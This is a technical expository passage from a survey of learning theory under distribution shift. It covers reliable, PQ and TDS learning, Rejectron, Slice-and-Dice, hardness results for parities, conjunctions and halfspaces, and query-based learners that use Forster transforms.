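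### Why Rejectron does not already imply this result

Goldwasser and colleagues had already obtained the same kind of trade-off with Rejectron, given an oracle that finds the function in C with the fewest errors on any data set. For noisy data, Rejectron repeats each training point Λ times in the artificial data set, far fewer than the n + 1 times it uses for noise-free data. With enough data, the rejection rate is at most about 2/Λ, and the error is at most about 2Λ times the training error of the best function, plus its test error. If the best function errs on 1 per cent of the training labels and none of the test labels, Λ = 20 gives a rejection rate of at most about 10 per cent and an error of at most about 40 per cent. In terms of η, the error bound is 4λ/η.

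Theorem 32 does not follow from this, because an agnostic TDS learner is a weaker subroutine than Rejectron's oracle. The first of two reasons Klivans and colleagues give is that the TDS learner's error only has to be within a constant factor of the best possible, while Rejectron needs the exact minimum.

A noise-free example shows how much Rejectron depends on an exact oracle. Suppose there are 1,000 test points, and some function in C fits all training points but disagrees with the classifier h on 50 test points. The artificial data set gives every test point the opposite of h's label, so this function makes 950 errors and h makes 1,000. An oracle that may exceed the minimum by 6 per cent could return h. Rejectron would then find no disagreement, stop searching and accept every test point, even if h is wrong on those 50.

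The second reason is that Rejectron needs an oracle whose output belongs to C, while a TDS learner may return any classifier. Rejectron needs this restriction to bound its rejection rate, because the functions that define its selector must come from a class of limited VC dimension. TDSBoost avoids the restriction by using fresh samples to measure how often points from P reach each leaf.

In exchange for this weaker subroutine, TDSBoost makes far more calls. With ε = 0.05, Rejectron searches the class at most 20 times.

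## What cannot be learned efficiently without assumptions on the training data

TDSBoost turns any distribution-free TDS learner into a PQ learner, so a class that is hard for PQ learning is also hard for TDS learning. Evidence that some classes are hard for PQ learning comes from reliable learning, a model with noisy labels but no distribution shift. In 2021 Kalai and Kanade proved that reliable learning and PQ learning are equivalent when the learners must work for every distribution. Together with the 2026 theorem, this implies that all three models are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

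### Reliable learning

A spam filter that discards an important message does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (2012), defined a learning task for such cases, where the learner must almost never make the costly kind of error. Training and test points come from the same distribution, but the labels y may be noisy or follow no rule in the class C. A false positive is a point with y = −1 that the classifier h labels +1, and a false negative is the reverse. A positive reliable learner must satisfy, with high probability,

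Pr(h = +1 and y = −1) ≤ ε,

Pr(h = −1 and y = +1) ≤ opt₊ + ε.

Here opt₊ is the lowest false negative rate of any function in C that makes no false positives. The definition assumes that C includes the function that labels everything −1, so that at least one such function exists. Negative reliable learning is the same task with false positives and false negatives swapped.

A fully reliable learner must avoid both false positives and false negatives, but it may abstain. It is compared with pairs of functions in C, where a pair labels a point if its two functions agree and abstains if they differ. The learner may err on at most a fraction ε of points, and its abstention rate may exceed that of the best error-free pair by at most ε. A learner can achieve this by running a positive reliable learner and a negative reliable learner and abstaining where the two disagree.

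Suppose the hypotheses are threshold functions on [0, 1] and points are spread uniformly. Labels are −1 below 0.4, +1 above 0.6, and +1 or −1 with equal probability in between. The best threshold without false positives is 0.6, which misses the positive points between 0.4 and 0.6, so opt₊ = 0.1. The best threshold without false negatives is 0.4. The best fully reliable pair combines the two and abstains on the 20 per cent of points between them. An agnostic learner, which only minimises the total number of errors, could choose any threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, since each errs on 10 per cent of points.

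Reliable learning is at least as hard as PAC learning. If some function in C fits all the labels, opt₊ is zero, so a positive reliable learner makes few errors of either kind. Kalai and colleagues show that reliable learning is also no harder than agnostic learning. Their reduction keeps each +1 label with probability 1/2 + ε/4, changes it to −1 otherwise, and leaves the −1 labels alone. For ε = 0.1, a positive point then has the label +1 with probability 0.525 and −1 with probability 0.475. Predicting −1 on that point instead of +1 raises the expected error by only 0.05, while predicting +1 on a negative point raises it by 1. A false positive therefore adds 20 times as much error as a false negative, and an agnostic learner that minimises total error on the altered data to within ε²/2 is positive reliable on the original data.

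### Slice-and-Dice: from reliable learning to PQ learning

Rejectron needs an oracle that finds the function with the fewest errors on arbitrarily labelled data. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, reaches error and rejection rates of at most ε using only a reliable learner, which may return classifiers outside C.

1. Train a classifier c on the labelled data from P, with error at most ε/4. A reliable learner can do this because these labels contain no noise.
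2. Slice the domain into the part where c = −1 and the part where c = +1. If a part contains almost no training points, reject all of it.
3. In the negative part, build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of training points with their true labels, which are nearly all −1. The other half consists of the test points not yet rejected, all labelled +1.
4. Run the positive reliable learner on this data set and reject every point in the negative part that the resulting classifier labels +1.
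5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the remaining test points. Stop when the new classifier labels less than a fraction ε/8 of them +1, or when at most a fraction ε/4 of the test distribution is left.
6. Treat the positive part in the same way, with all signs reversed and a negative reliable learner.

The final classifier uses the labels of c wherever the algorithm has not rejected.

The slicing step is necessary, as the earlier four-point example with homogeneous halfspaces shows. In that example, the algorithm should reject v and −v and keep the training points u and −u. No line through the origin has both u and −u on its negative side, so no halfspace in C can separate the training points from the new ones. Suppose that c labels −u and v negative. A line through the origin can separate these two points. The artificial data set for this slice contains −u with both labels and v with the label +1.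 A positive reliable learner must label −u negative to avoid false positives, and it can label v positive without error. The algorithm therefore rejects v and keeps −u. Among the points that c labels positive, it rejects −v and keeps u.

The proof that the error is small uses the true rule f. On the artificial data for the negative part, f makes no false positives, because the only points labelled −1 are training points on which f is −1. The reliable learner's classifier must therefore label almost as many of the test points +1 as f does. If c is wrong on 20 per cent of the remaining test points in this part, f labels those points +1, so the algorithm rejects at least about 20 per cent of the remaining points in the next round. It may not reject exactly the points that c gets wrong, but it can't stop while many of them remain.

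The rejection rate stays low because each classifier makes very few false positives. The algorithm rejects a training point in the negative part only if a reliable learner's classifier makes a false positive there or c mislabelled the point. The false positives add up to at most ε/4 over all rounds, and the errors of c add at most another ε/4, so the negative part contributes at most ε/2. The negative and positive parts together contribute at most ε.

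Each round rejects at least a fraction ε/8 of the remaining test points, so (8/ε) ln(4/ε) rounds are enough for each part. For ε = 0.1 this is about 295 rounds, and the reliable learner needs an error parameter of about 0.00004 to keep total false positives low.

### From PQ learning back to reliable learning

The opposite conversion starts from noisy labelled data with no distribution shift and creates an artificial shift. To get a positive reliable classifier, it runs the PQ learner with the points labelled −1 as the training set and the points labelled +1, with their labels removed, as the test set. The final classifier outputs −1 where the PQ learner outputs −1, and +1 where the PQ learner outputs +1 or abstains.

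This works because the training set contains no noise relative to c*, the function in C that achieves opt₊. Since c* makes no false positives, it labels every training point −1, so the PQ learner can treat c* as the true rule. The learner abstains on few training points, and if the test sample also includes fresh training points, as described earlier for mixtures, it mislabels few of them too. The final classifier therefore makes few false positives. A false negative is a test point that the PQ learner labels −1. Either c* labels it −1 too, which happens with probability opt₊, or the learner disagrees with c*, which is rare.

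In the earlier example with thresholds, the training points lie between 0 and 0.6 and the test points between 0.4 and 1. The training labels do not determine whether points above 0.6 are positive, so the PQ learner has to abstain on most of them, and the final classifier labels the points it abstains on +1. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the PQ learner can abstain only rarely because training points are common there, and it labels nearly everything −1. The final classifier is therefore close to the threshold at 0.6, the best positive reliable function.

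With TDSBoost, a TDS learner can replace the PQ learner here, so even an algorithm that only accepts or rejects whole test sets can be used to build a spam filter with almost no false positives. The construction runs in polynomial time but is impractical.

### Parities, which only noise makes hard

A parity function labels a string of d bits +1 if it has an odd number of ones in a hidden set of positions, and −1 otherwise. Kalai and Kanade show that linear algebra gives a PQ learner for this class. If +1 is written as 1 and −1 as 0, adding strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, adds their labels in the same way. The training labels therefore determine the label of any test string that is a sum of training strings.

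Suppose d = 3 and the training data are 110 with label +1 and 011 with label −1. The test string 101 is their sum, so its label must be +1. The string 100 is not a sum of training strings. The hidden set could be the first position alone, which gives 100 the label +1, or the last two positions, which gives it −1. The learner labels every string that is a sum of training strings and abstains on the rest.

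This learner never mislabels a test point, whatever the test distribution. It rejects few strings from P because, among any n + 1 strings, at most d are not sums of the others. The probability that a new string from P is not a sum of some of the n training strings is therefore at most d/(n + 1), averaged over training sets. For d = 100, 10,000 training strings bring this below 1 per cent.

A positive reliable learner for parities is just as simple. It labels a string −1 if the string is a sum of strings with negative labels, and +1 otherwise. Any parity function without false positives must also label all these sums −1, so none can have fewer false negatives than this learner.

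This method fails if both kinds of label may be wrong, because a single false equation can spoil the whole solution. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for learning parities from noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems rely on none existing. Klivans and colleagues (2026) describe TDS learning as strictly easier than agnostic learning, which is true for parities only if learning them from noisy labels is hard.

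Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, found a similar gap for majority functions, which output the most common value among a chosen set of bits. Their fully reliable learner runs in time roughly 2^√n for n bits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. No known algorithm for agnostically learning majorities has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. By the equivalences, the faster running time also applies to PQ and TDS learning.

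The difference comes from the polynomials these algorithms rely on. PAC learning only needs a polynomial with the same sign as the true rule. The agnostic algorithm needs one that is close to −1 on every negative point and close to +1 on every positive point. For positive reliable learning, the polynomial must be close to −1 on negative points but can take any value from about 1 upwards on positive ones. For example, a disjunction is positive if at least one of the bits x₁, …, xₙ is 1. The polynomial 2(x₁ + … + xₙ) − 1 equals −1 if all bits are 0 and is at least 1 otherwise, so degree 1 is enough for positive reliable learning. Keeping the polynomial close to +1 on all positive points, as the agnostic algorithm needs, requires a degree of order √n.

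### Conjunctions and DNF formulas

A conjunction is an "and" of conditions on single bits, such as "x₁ = 1 and x₄ = 0". Conjunctions are one of the easiest classes to learn from noise-free data. The learner starts with all possible conditions and deletes each one that some positive example violates. The same method works if only the negative labels are unreliable. If the positive labels are unreliable instead, learning appears to become hard, because a learner for this case would also solve a much older problem.

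That problem is learning DNF formulas, which join up to s conjunctions, called terms, with "or". A spam filter of this form might flag a message that contains "Nigeria", "bank", "transaction" and "million", or one that contains some other combination of words. In the 1984 paper that introduced PAC learning, Valiant asked whether DNF formulas can be PAC learned efficiently, and the question is still open.

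To see how a positive reliable learner for conjunctions would answer this question, suppose that a DNF formula with s terms labels the data and that half of the labels are positive. No term produces false positives, because the formula is true whenever any of its terms is true. Every positive example satisfies at least one term, so some term covers at least 1/s of the positive examples. That term misses at most a (1 − 1/s)/2 fraction of all points, so opt₊ is at most (1 − 1/s)/2.

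With s = 10, opt₊ is at most 45 per cent. A reliable learner run with ε = 0.0125 then returns a classifier with at most 1.25 per cent false positives and 46.25 per cent false negatives, for a total error of at most 47.5 per cent. This is only slightly better than a coin toss, but enough for boosting. If one label is much more common than the other, always predicting that label also beats a coin toss.

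Ordinary boosting works here, although it failed for TDS learners. No matter how the booster reweights the data, the same formula still labels them and some term covers at least 1/s of the positive weight. A distribution-free reliable learner therefore supplies a new weak classifier in every round.

By the equivalences, an efficient PQ or TDS learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient learner for DNF formulas, which most researchers doubt exists. As Kalai and Kanade note, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2016 that DNF formulas are hard to learn if it is hard to certify that random k-SAT formulas have no solution.

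### Halfspaces and their intersections

Halfspaces are also easy to learn from noise-free data using linear programming. In 2026 Klivans and colleagues showed that TDS learning halfspaces to error ε for every training distribution is at least as hard as PAC learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces, up to a constant factor. An intersection of k halfspaces labels a point +1 if all k halfspaces do.

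The argument mirrors the one for DNF formulas. Every negative point lies outside at least one of the k halfspaces, so one of them excludes at least 1/k of the negative points. That halfspace makes no false negatives, because every positive point lies inside it. A negative reliable learner for single halfspaces therefore finds a classifier with an error of at most 1/2 − 1/(2k) + 2ε on balanced data. If ε is smaller than 1/(4k), this is better than random guessing, and boosting combines such classifiers into an accurate one for the intersection.

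Converting a TDS learner to a PQ learner and then to a reliable learner increases the error by a factor of about 20. A TDS learner for single halfspaces that is efficient only at an error of about 0.3 per cent would be enough to learn an intersection of two halfspaces efficiently. This would settle a long-standing open question, because nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for learning such intersections under arbitrary distributions.

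Tiegel (2026) points out in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that there is hardly any evidence that learning intersections of two halfspaces is hard either. The problem is NP-hard if the learner must output an intersection of a constant number of halfspaces, but a TDS learner may output any classifier. The evidence of hardness for learners that may output any classifier is for intersections of more than two halfspaces.

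Klivans and Sherstov gave the first such evidence in 2006 (journal version 2009). They showed that an intersection of n^c halfspaces in n dimensions, for any constant c > 0, can decrypt messages in Regev's public-key system. Anyone can encrypt bits with the public key to produce as many pairs of ciphertext and bit as they like. An efficient learner could train on these pairs and then decrypt other people's messages. Breaking the system would give efficient algorithms for finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Much of modern cryptography assumes that no such algorithms exist.

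Tiegel's result, first presented in 2024, requires far fewer halfspaces. If these lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections whose number of halfspaces grows faster than log log n. With log n halfspaces, learning takes time at least exponential in log² n / log log n, up to a constant factor in the exponent. With √n halfspaces, the time is exponential in √n.

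His proof constructs hard-to-learn data directly, without encryption. The points look Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one. Along that direction, positive and negative points lie in alternating thin layers, known as "parallel pancakes". He arranges the layers so that the data are hard to tell from Gaussian points with random labels. A quadratic inequality can exclude one negative layer, so k of them can exclude k layers. Adding the squares and products of the coordinates as new coordinates turns each quadratic inequality into a halfspace and raises the dimension only to about n².

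The same assumption therefore implies that no algorithm can TDS learn halfspaces in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. If ε shrinks with n faster than 1/log log n, the running time must grow faster than any polynomial in n. The lattice results do not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n for each fixed ε, with an exponent that rises as ε falls.

For a fixed number k of halfspaces, Tiegel proves a lower bound that doesn't rely on any conjecture but applies only to statistical query algorithms. These algorithms receive averages over the data distribution, each accurate to within a small tolerance, instead of individual examples. To learn an intersection of k halfspaces, such an algorithm needs either a tolerance of n^(−ck), for some constant c > 0, or a number of queries exponential in some power of n. Estimating averages that precisely from samples would take a number of examples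 equal to n raised to a power proportional to k.

### Why a margin does not remove the barrier

A halfspace has a margin if no data point lies close to its hyperplane. A margin often makes learning easier. For example, the perceptron, a classic algorithm for noise-free data, makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes if all points have length at most R and lie at least γ from a separating hyperplane through the origin. One might hope that a margin would also make TDS learning tractable, since fewer test points could then lie where the classifier is uncertain.

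Conjunctions show that a moderate margin is not enough. A conjunction that requires k particular bits to be 1 is a halfspace, because it is true exactly when those bits sum to at least k − 1/2. The sum is a whole number, so it differs from k − 1/2 by at least 1/2, and every point is at least 1/(2√k) from the hyperplane. (Adding the opposite of each bit as a new coordinate handles conditions of the form "xᵢ = 0".) With 100 bits, the distance is at least 0.05, while the points have length at most 10. A TDS learner for halfspaces that is efficient for margins of this size would therefore also learn conjunctions efficiently, which would give an efficient learner for DNF formulas.

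TDSBoost also works for a TDS learner that needs a margin, because it only runs the learner on subsets of the original data, and removing points cannot bring the remaining ones closer to the hyperplane. The hard intersections in Tiegel's proof also have a margin, and his lower bound nearly matches the running time of existing algorithms that use a margin. The argument from conjunctions does not cover a margin that stays at a fixed fraction of the points' length as the dimension grows, because the margin of conjunctions shrinks relative to that length.

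### Results by class

In the table, "hard" means that no algorithm runs in time polynomial in the dimension n and 1/ε, assuming the conjecture in the third column is true. All entries are for distribution-free learning from random examples.

| Class | What is proved | Conjecture | PAC | Reliable, PQ and TDS | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | Linear algebra gives a PQ learner | Parities with noisy labels are hard to learn | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
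| Majorities | Fully reliable learning takes about 2^√n time | None | Polynomial | At most about 2^√n | Best known time is exponential in n |
| Conjunctions | A reliable learner yields a DNF learner | DNF formulas are hard to PAC learn | Polynomial | Hard | Hard |
| Halfspaces | A TDS learner with error ε yields a learner for intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces | Lattice problems are hard | Polynomial | Hard | Hard |
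| Halfspaces with a margin of order 1/n | The class includes conjunctions | DNF formulas are hard to PAC learn | Polynomial | Hard | Hard |

### What was unknown before May 2026

The entries for reliable and PQ learning follow from work published by 2021, but those for TDS learning of conjunctions and halfspaces do not. Until 2026, the only general conversion went from PQ to TDS learning, so TDS learning could still have been easy even though PQ learning was hard. When Klivans and colleagues introduced TDS learning in 2024, they presented it partly as a way to avoid reliable learners, which appeared too slow even for simple classes. Their hardness result was for monotone functions, a far richer class than halfspaces. It was unknown whether halfspaces had an efficient distribution-free TDS learner, even with a margin.

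An earlier sign of hardness is the lower bound in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) for TDS learners that examine the test distribution only through statistical queries. Such a learner cannot achieve error ε = 1/d⁴ in d dimensions with polynomially many training examples and queries whose tolerance is polynomial in 1/d. The 2026 paper presents its results as the first hardness results for distribution-free TDS learning of halfspaces. They are the first to apply to every kind of algorithm, but unlike the statistical query bound, they depend on unproven conjectures.

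## Halfspaces: how Gaussian training data or label queries make both models efficient

The hardness results above concern learners that must succeed for every training distribution and that see only random examples. Halfspaces become much easier to learn if the training data follow a Gaussian distribution or if the learner can ask for the labels of points it chooses. In both cases, the learner can estimate the true halfspace's normal vector, which is perpendicular to its hyperplane, and label only the points far enough from the estimated boundary. The data are realizable throughout, meaning that a single halfspace labels every training and test point.

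### Where an estimated halfspace can be wrong

Let the true rule be a homogeneous halfspace f(x) = sign(w·x), where w has length 1. The learner has an estimate ŵ, also of length 1, at an angle of at most θ from w, and uses the classifier h(x) = sign(ŵ·x). The classifier is certainly right on every point with

|ŵ·x| > sin θ · ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. To see this, let φ be the angle between x and ŵ. Since ŵ·x = ‖x‖ cos φ, the condition means that φ differs from 90 degrees by more than θ. The angle between x and w differs from φ by at most θ, so it is on the same side of 90 degrees and both vectors give x the same label.

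The remaining points form the disagreement region, a thin double wedge around the estimated boundary. Each of these points lies on or beyond the boundary defined by some vector within θ of ŵ. A selector that abstains exactly in this region makes no errors on the points it accepts, under any test distribution.

The rejection rate depends on how many training points fall in the region. Under a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, all directions are equally likely, and for small θ the region contains a fraction of about θ√(2d/π) of the points. The factor √d appears because in high dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given vector, and so lie close to the boundary. For d = 100 and a rejection rate of 0.05, θ must be about 0.0063 radians, or 0.36 degrees.

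At this angle, h and f disagree on θ/π, or 0.2 per cent, of the training distribution. The region is 25 times as large because it contains the possible errors for every candidate near ŵ, not just the true rule. Researchers in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, call a bound on this ratio the disagreement coefficient. The same construction works for any class and training distribution with a moderate coefficient, provided the learner can fit the training data and recognise points in the region.

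Linear programming finds a halfspace that fits all the training labels. In 100 dimensions, it needs on the order of 50,000 examples to reach an error of 0.2 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A simpler method multiplies each training point by its label and averages the results, which gives a vector in the direction of w. It needs about 3.9 million examples to reach the same error.

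### The matching test for a whole test set

The earlier conversion turns this selector into a TDS learner by counting the test points in the disagreement region. Since the selector makes no errors on the points it accepts, the learner can allot the whole permitted test error to abstentions. For ε = 0.1, the region may therefore contain 5 per cent of the training distribution instead of 2.5 per cent, and the learner accepts if at most 7.5 per cent of about 3,000 test points fall in the region. The number of test points does not depend on the dimension, because the learner fixes the region before it sees them.

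The table applies both learners to four test distributions, with d = 100 and θ = 0.0063.

| Test distribution | PQ learner abstains on | TDS verdict for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 5% | Accept |
| Every point ten times as far from the origin | 5% | Accept |
| 90% as in training, 10% exactly on the true boundary | 14.5% | Reject |
| Squeezed tenfold in the direction of w | 47% | Reject |

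In the second row, the total variation distance is almost 1, so the general bound on abstention from the definition of PQ learning is useless. The learner still labels 95 per cent of the points because only their directions matter. For the same reason, the few distant points that made a moment test fail in the earlier example have almost no effect here.

The last row shows the opposite weakness. The TDS learner rejects these points because the region contains 47 per cent of them, even though the classifier h would misclassify at most 2 per cent.

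In 2024 Klivans and colleagues used the disagreement region in this way. For each test point x, their algorithm finds the largest and smallest values of v·x among all unit vectors v close to ŵ. The point is in the region if these values have different signs, and the algorithm rejects the test set if more than a 3ε/4 fraction of its points are in the region. Their proof requires a more accurate estimate than the algorithm needs, because it allows for Gaussian points of length up to √(4d/ε). For d = 100 and ε = 0.1 this is about 63, although nearly all such points have length close to 10. As a result, their number of training examples grows as (d/ε)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, while the calculation above gives d^1.5/ε.

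They also describe a test that needs less training data. It checks that each candidate near ŵ individually disagrees with h on few test points, instead of counting the points on which any candidate disagrees. The angle θ then only has to be of order ε, not ε/√d, but the test needs on the order of d⁴/ε² test points. It was designed for noisy labels but also works for realizable data.

### When nearly all training labels agree

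The boundary of a general halfspace sign(w·x − τ) need not pass through the origin, and if τ is large, the training data may contain no information about w. For example, if τ = 10, a Gaussian point is positive with probability about 10⁻²³, so every training label will almost certainly be −1.

Abstaining wherever the label is uncertain fails here because the selector would abstain on nearly half of the training distribution. Any point x longer than 10 would be positive if w pointed towards it, and no training label rules this out. About 48 per cent of fresh points from the training distribution are longer than 10. More training data does not help until the sample is large enough to contain positive points.

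The learner can instead label everything −1, which is almost always right on the training distribution. The danger is a test distribution that places many points far out in the hidden direction w. The learner can rule this out without knowing w by comparing moments. For every direction v and every even number k, Markov's inequality gives

Q(v·x ≥ τ) ≤ E_Q[(v·x)^k] / τ^k,

where E_Q is the average over the test distribution. The quantity (v·x)^k is a polynomial of degree k in the coordinates of x. If all moments of the test sample up to degree k match those of the Gaussian, its average is therefore close to the Gaussian value, which is 1 for k = 2 and 3 for k = 4.

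Suppose ε = 0.05. With moments up to degree 4, the bound 3/τ⁴ is at most 0.05 once τ is at least 2.78, which means at most one training label in 370 is positive. If positive labels are rarer than this, the learner compares moments and, if they match, accepts and outputs the constant classifier −1. If they are more common, it has enough of them to estimate w and τ, and it can use the disagreement region as before. This estimate is harder than for a homogeneous halfspace. At τ = 2.78, the average of label times point still points along w but is 48 times shorter, so the same accuracy takes about 2,300 times as many examples.

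Using a higher degree reduces the labelled data the learner needs but increases the number of moments. Moments up to degree 2 would cover only halfspaces with fewer than one positive label in about 260,000, so the learner would need far more labelled data to estimate the rest. But in 100 dimensions there are about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4. As ε shrinks, a degree of order log(1/ε) keeps the number of labelled examples needed for the estimate polynomial in d and 1/ε. This gives a running time of d^O(log 1/ε), which Klivans and colleagues proved in 2024 for TDS learning of general halfspaces under a Gaussian. The running time is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but each halving of ε raises the exponent by a constant.

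A PQ learner cannot use the moment test directly, because a failed test gives no information about which points to reject. Goel and colleagues replace it with a search for outliers. If the moments are too large, some polynomial p of low degree has a much larger average square on the test points than under the Gaussian. The points where p(x)² is largest are then almost all foreign to the training distribution, so the selector rejects them, and the search continues with the rest. When it ends, the accepted test points satisfy

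E_Q[p(x)² g(x)] ≤ (200/α) · E_P[p(x)²]

for every polynomial p up to the chosen degree, while the selector rejects at most a share α·TV(P, Q) + ε/2 of the training distribution. The parameter α sets the balance between the two bounds.

This is weaker than matching moments, but Markov's inequality only needs an upper bound. Setting p(x) = (v·x)^(k/2) shows that few accepted points lie far from the origin in any direction v. With α = 0.025 and ε = 0.05, the extra factor is 8,000, so the degree must be much higher than 4, though still of order log(1/ε). The PQ learner of Goel and colleagues therefore also runs in time d^O(log 1/ε) on realizable halfspaces. For this class and training distribution, the known upper bounds for the two models have the same form.

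### A lower bound of the same form

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* gives evidence that the logarithm in the exponent is unavoidable. The difficulty is detecting a change in one hidden direction. A test distribution can be exactly Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to an unknown v and match the Gaussian's first k moments along v, yet still place more than 3ε of its probability mass beyond a point τ along v that Gaussian data almost never reach.

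Suppose a TDS learner has seen only negative training labels. If the test points are Gaussian, it must accept and return a classifier that labels little more than a fraction ε of them positive. If the test points come from the altered distribution, the true halfspace may label points positive when their projection onto v exceeds τ. The learner must then either reject or return a classifier that labels at least a fraction 2ε of the test points positive. We can tell from either response that the test data are not Gaussian, so TDS learning is at least as hard as detecting the hidden change.

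This detection is provably hard for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages returned with a small error. Such an algorithm needs either queries accurate to within k^(10k)·d^(−0.1k) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. The result is purely asymptotic, because the required accuracy falls below 1 only when d exceeds k^100, which is about 10³⁰ for k = 2.

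*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives the resulting lower bound as d^Ω(log 1/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The bound holds in the statistical query model when the dimension d is at most polynomial in 1/ε, so ε must shrink at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/d. It therefore does not rule out a better algorithm for fixed ε as d grows, or one that uses individual examples in a way that cannot be simulated using averages.

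The lower bound also applies to PQ learners that use statistical queries, since converting them to TDS learners takes only one more query. It does not apply to homogeneous halfspaces, because half of their training labels are positive, which makes the direction easy to estimate.

### Asking for labels before the test

The second way to make halfspaces tractable is to let the learner make membership queries, which are requests for the true label of any point it chooses. Theorem 12 of the equivalence paper by Klivans and colleagues gives a PQ learner that uses such queries and works for any training distribution. It runs in time polynomial in the dimension d, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted failure probability.

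The learner must make all its queries before it sees the test points. Otherwise it could request labels for a sample of the test set and learn from those, and the distribution shift would no longer matter.

The hardness proof for halfspaces does not apply to such a learner. That proof uses a learner for single halfspaces to learn an intersection of several. The available labels are for the intersection, but the learner should find one of its hidden component halfspaces, so the reduction cannot answer queries about that component.

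With label queries, the learner can easily estimate w by drawing Gaussian points itself, querying their labels and averaging the points multiplied by their labels, as it does with Gaussian training data. But a polynomial number of queries gives only a moderately accurate estimate, and an arbitrary training distribution may place all its points extremely close to the boundary. The selector would then abstain on all of them.

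The algorithm avoids this by stretching the space. For a homogeneous halfspace, it repeats four steps.

1. Take the training points that have no label from an earlier round. Find a linear map A that spreads them evenly over all directions, once each image has been rescaled to length 1.
2. Draw Gaussian points in the new coordinates, map them back to the original space and query their labels. Average label times point to get an estimate ŵ of the normal vector in the new coordinates.
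3. Accept every rescaled point x with |ŵ·x| ≥ 2γ/3, where γ = 1/(2√d), and label it sign(ŵ·x).
4. Remove the accepted training points. Stop when at most a share ε/2 of the training sample is left.

### How the Forster transform creates a margin

The map in the first step is called a Forster transform. For example, the training points (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001), labelled by the sign of the second coordinate, are both within 0.001 radians of the boundary. Multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000 moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 45 degrees from the boundary.

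Linear maps turn homogeneous halfspaces into homogeneous halfspaces, so a homogeneous halfspace still labels the stretched points. An error of 0.1 radians in the new coordinates corresponds to an error of about 0.0001 radians in the old ones. The learner therefore gains accuracy where it is needed to label the training points, without making more queries.

In d dimensions, "evenly" means that for every unit vector u, the average of (u·x)² over the rescaled points lies between 1/(2d) and 3/(2d). For the unknown normal vector w, (w·x)² therefore averages at least 1/(2d). Since it is also at most 1, the reverse Markov inequality shows that at least a 1/(4d) fraction of the points satisfy (w·x)² ≥ 1/(4d). These points have a margin |w·x| of at least 1/(2√d) = γ. For d = 20, at least 1.25 per cent of the points have a margin of at least 0.11.

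Some data sets cannot be spread in this way. For example, if most of the points in a 20-dimensional space lie on a single plane through the origin, every linear map leaves them on a plane. A 2023 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Tzamos and Kane finds either a suitable map or a subspace that contains too many points. If it finds such a subspace, the learner continues within it. A selected subspace of dimension r contains at least a fraction r/d of the remaining points, and at least a fraction 1/(4r) of those have the required margin. The product is again 1/(4d), so the progress per round is the same.

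To handle halfspaces whose boundary does not pass through the origin, the learner replaces each point x by (x, 1), which turns sign(w·x − τ) into a homogeneous halfspace in d + 1 dimensions. If it needs the label of a point (x, c) with c ≠ 1, it queries the original halfspace at x/c and reverses the answer if c is negative. The case c = 0 has probability zero for the algorithm's random queries.

### What the queries cost

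Each round labels at least a 1/(4d) fraction of the remaining training points, so 4d·ln(2/ε) rounds are enough, or about 295 for d = 20 and ε = 0.05. The number of queries in each round is 2,000·(d/γ²) = 3.2 million times a logarithmic factor. For an overall failure probability of 0.05, that factor is about 13, which gives 43 million queries per round and nearly 13 billion in total.

Much of this comes from loose constants. The estimate only has to be within γ/3, or 0.037, of the true normal vector, and a direct calculation for Gaussian points shows that about 70,000 queries per round are enough. The number of rounds is also a worst-case bound. If each transform left the points spread like uniformly random directions, every round would label more than 60 per cent of them, and four rounds would be enough.

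The algorithm never uses the labels of the training points. It uses the points to choose the transforms, and needs many of them to ensure that a selector that accepts most of the sample also accepts most fresh points. The selectors it can produce have a VC dimension of order Td², up to a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of rounds. For d = 20 and ε = 0.05, the proof therefore requires about 47 million unlabelled points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

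A greater practical obstacle is that someone has to answer the queries. The algorithm queries random points that may look nothing like the training data, and a radiologist may have no meaningful label for a random array of pixels. The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic and correct answers to all queries.

### Why accepted points are never mislabelled

To label a new point, the learner goes through the rounds in order and uses the first round whose selector accepts the point. If no round accepts it, or if it lies outside every relevant subspace, the learner abstains.

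Suppose that in every round the estimate ŵ is within γ/3 of the true normal vector w in that round's coordinates. Then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 for any point x of length 1. If |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3, they have the same sign, so the label is correct. Any point with a margin of at least γ passes the selector, so each round makes progress.

The argument covers every point in the space, so with high probability over the random queries, the learner makes no errors on accepted points for any test distribution. It also does not need to see the test points before fixing its selector. The learner for homogeneous halfspaces with Gaussian training data has the same properties. An adversary who probes either selector after training can make it abstain but cannot find an accepted point with a wrong label. Rejectron lacks this protection because its guarantee holds only for the test set it has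 examined.

Learning theorists call this stronger requirement "reliable and probably useful" (RPU) learning. An RPU learner uses only training data, must be right whenever it gives a label, and must label most points from the training distribution.

According to the equivalence paper, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) proved in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* that RPU learning of halfspaces takes exponentially many membership queries. This does not contradict the result, because their learner may query only points within a ball of bounded radius, while the algorithm above may query any point in space.

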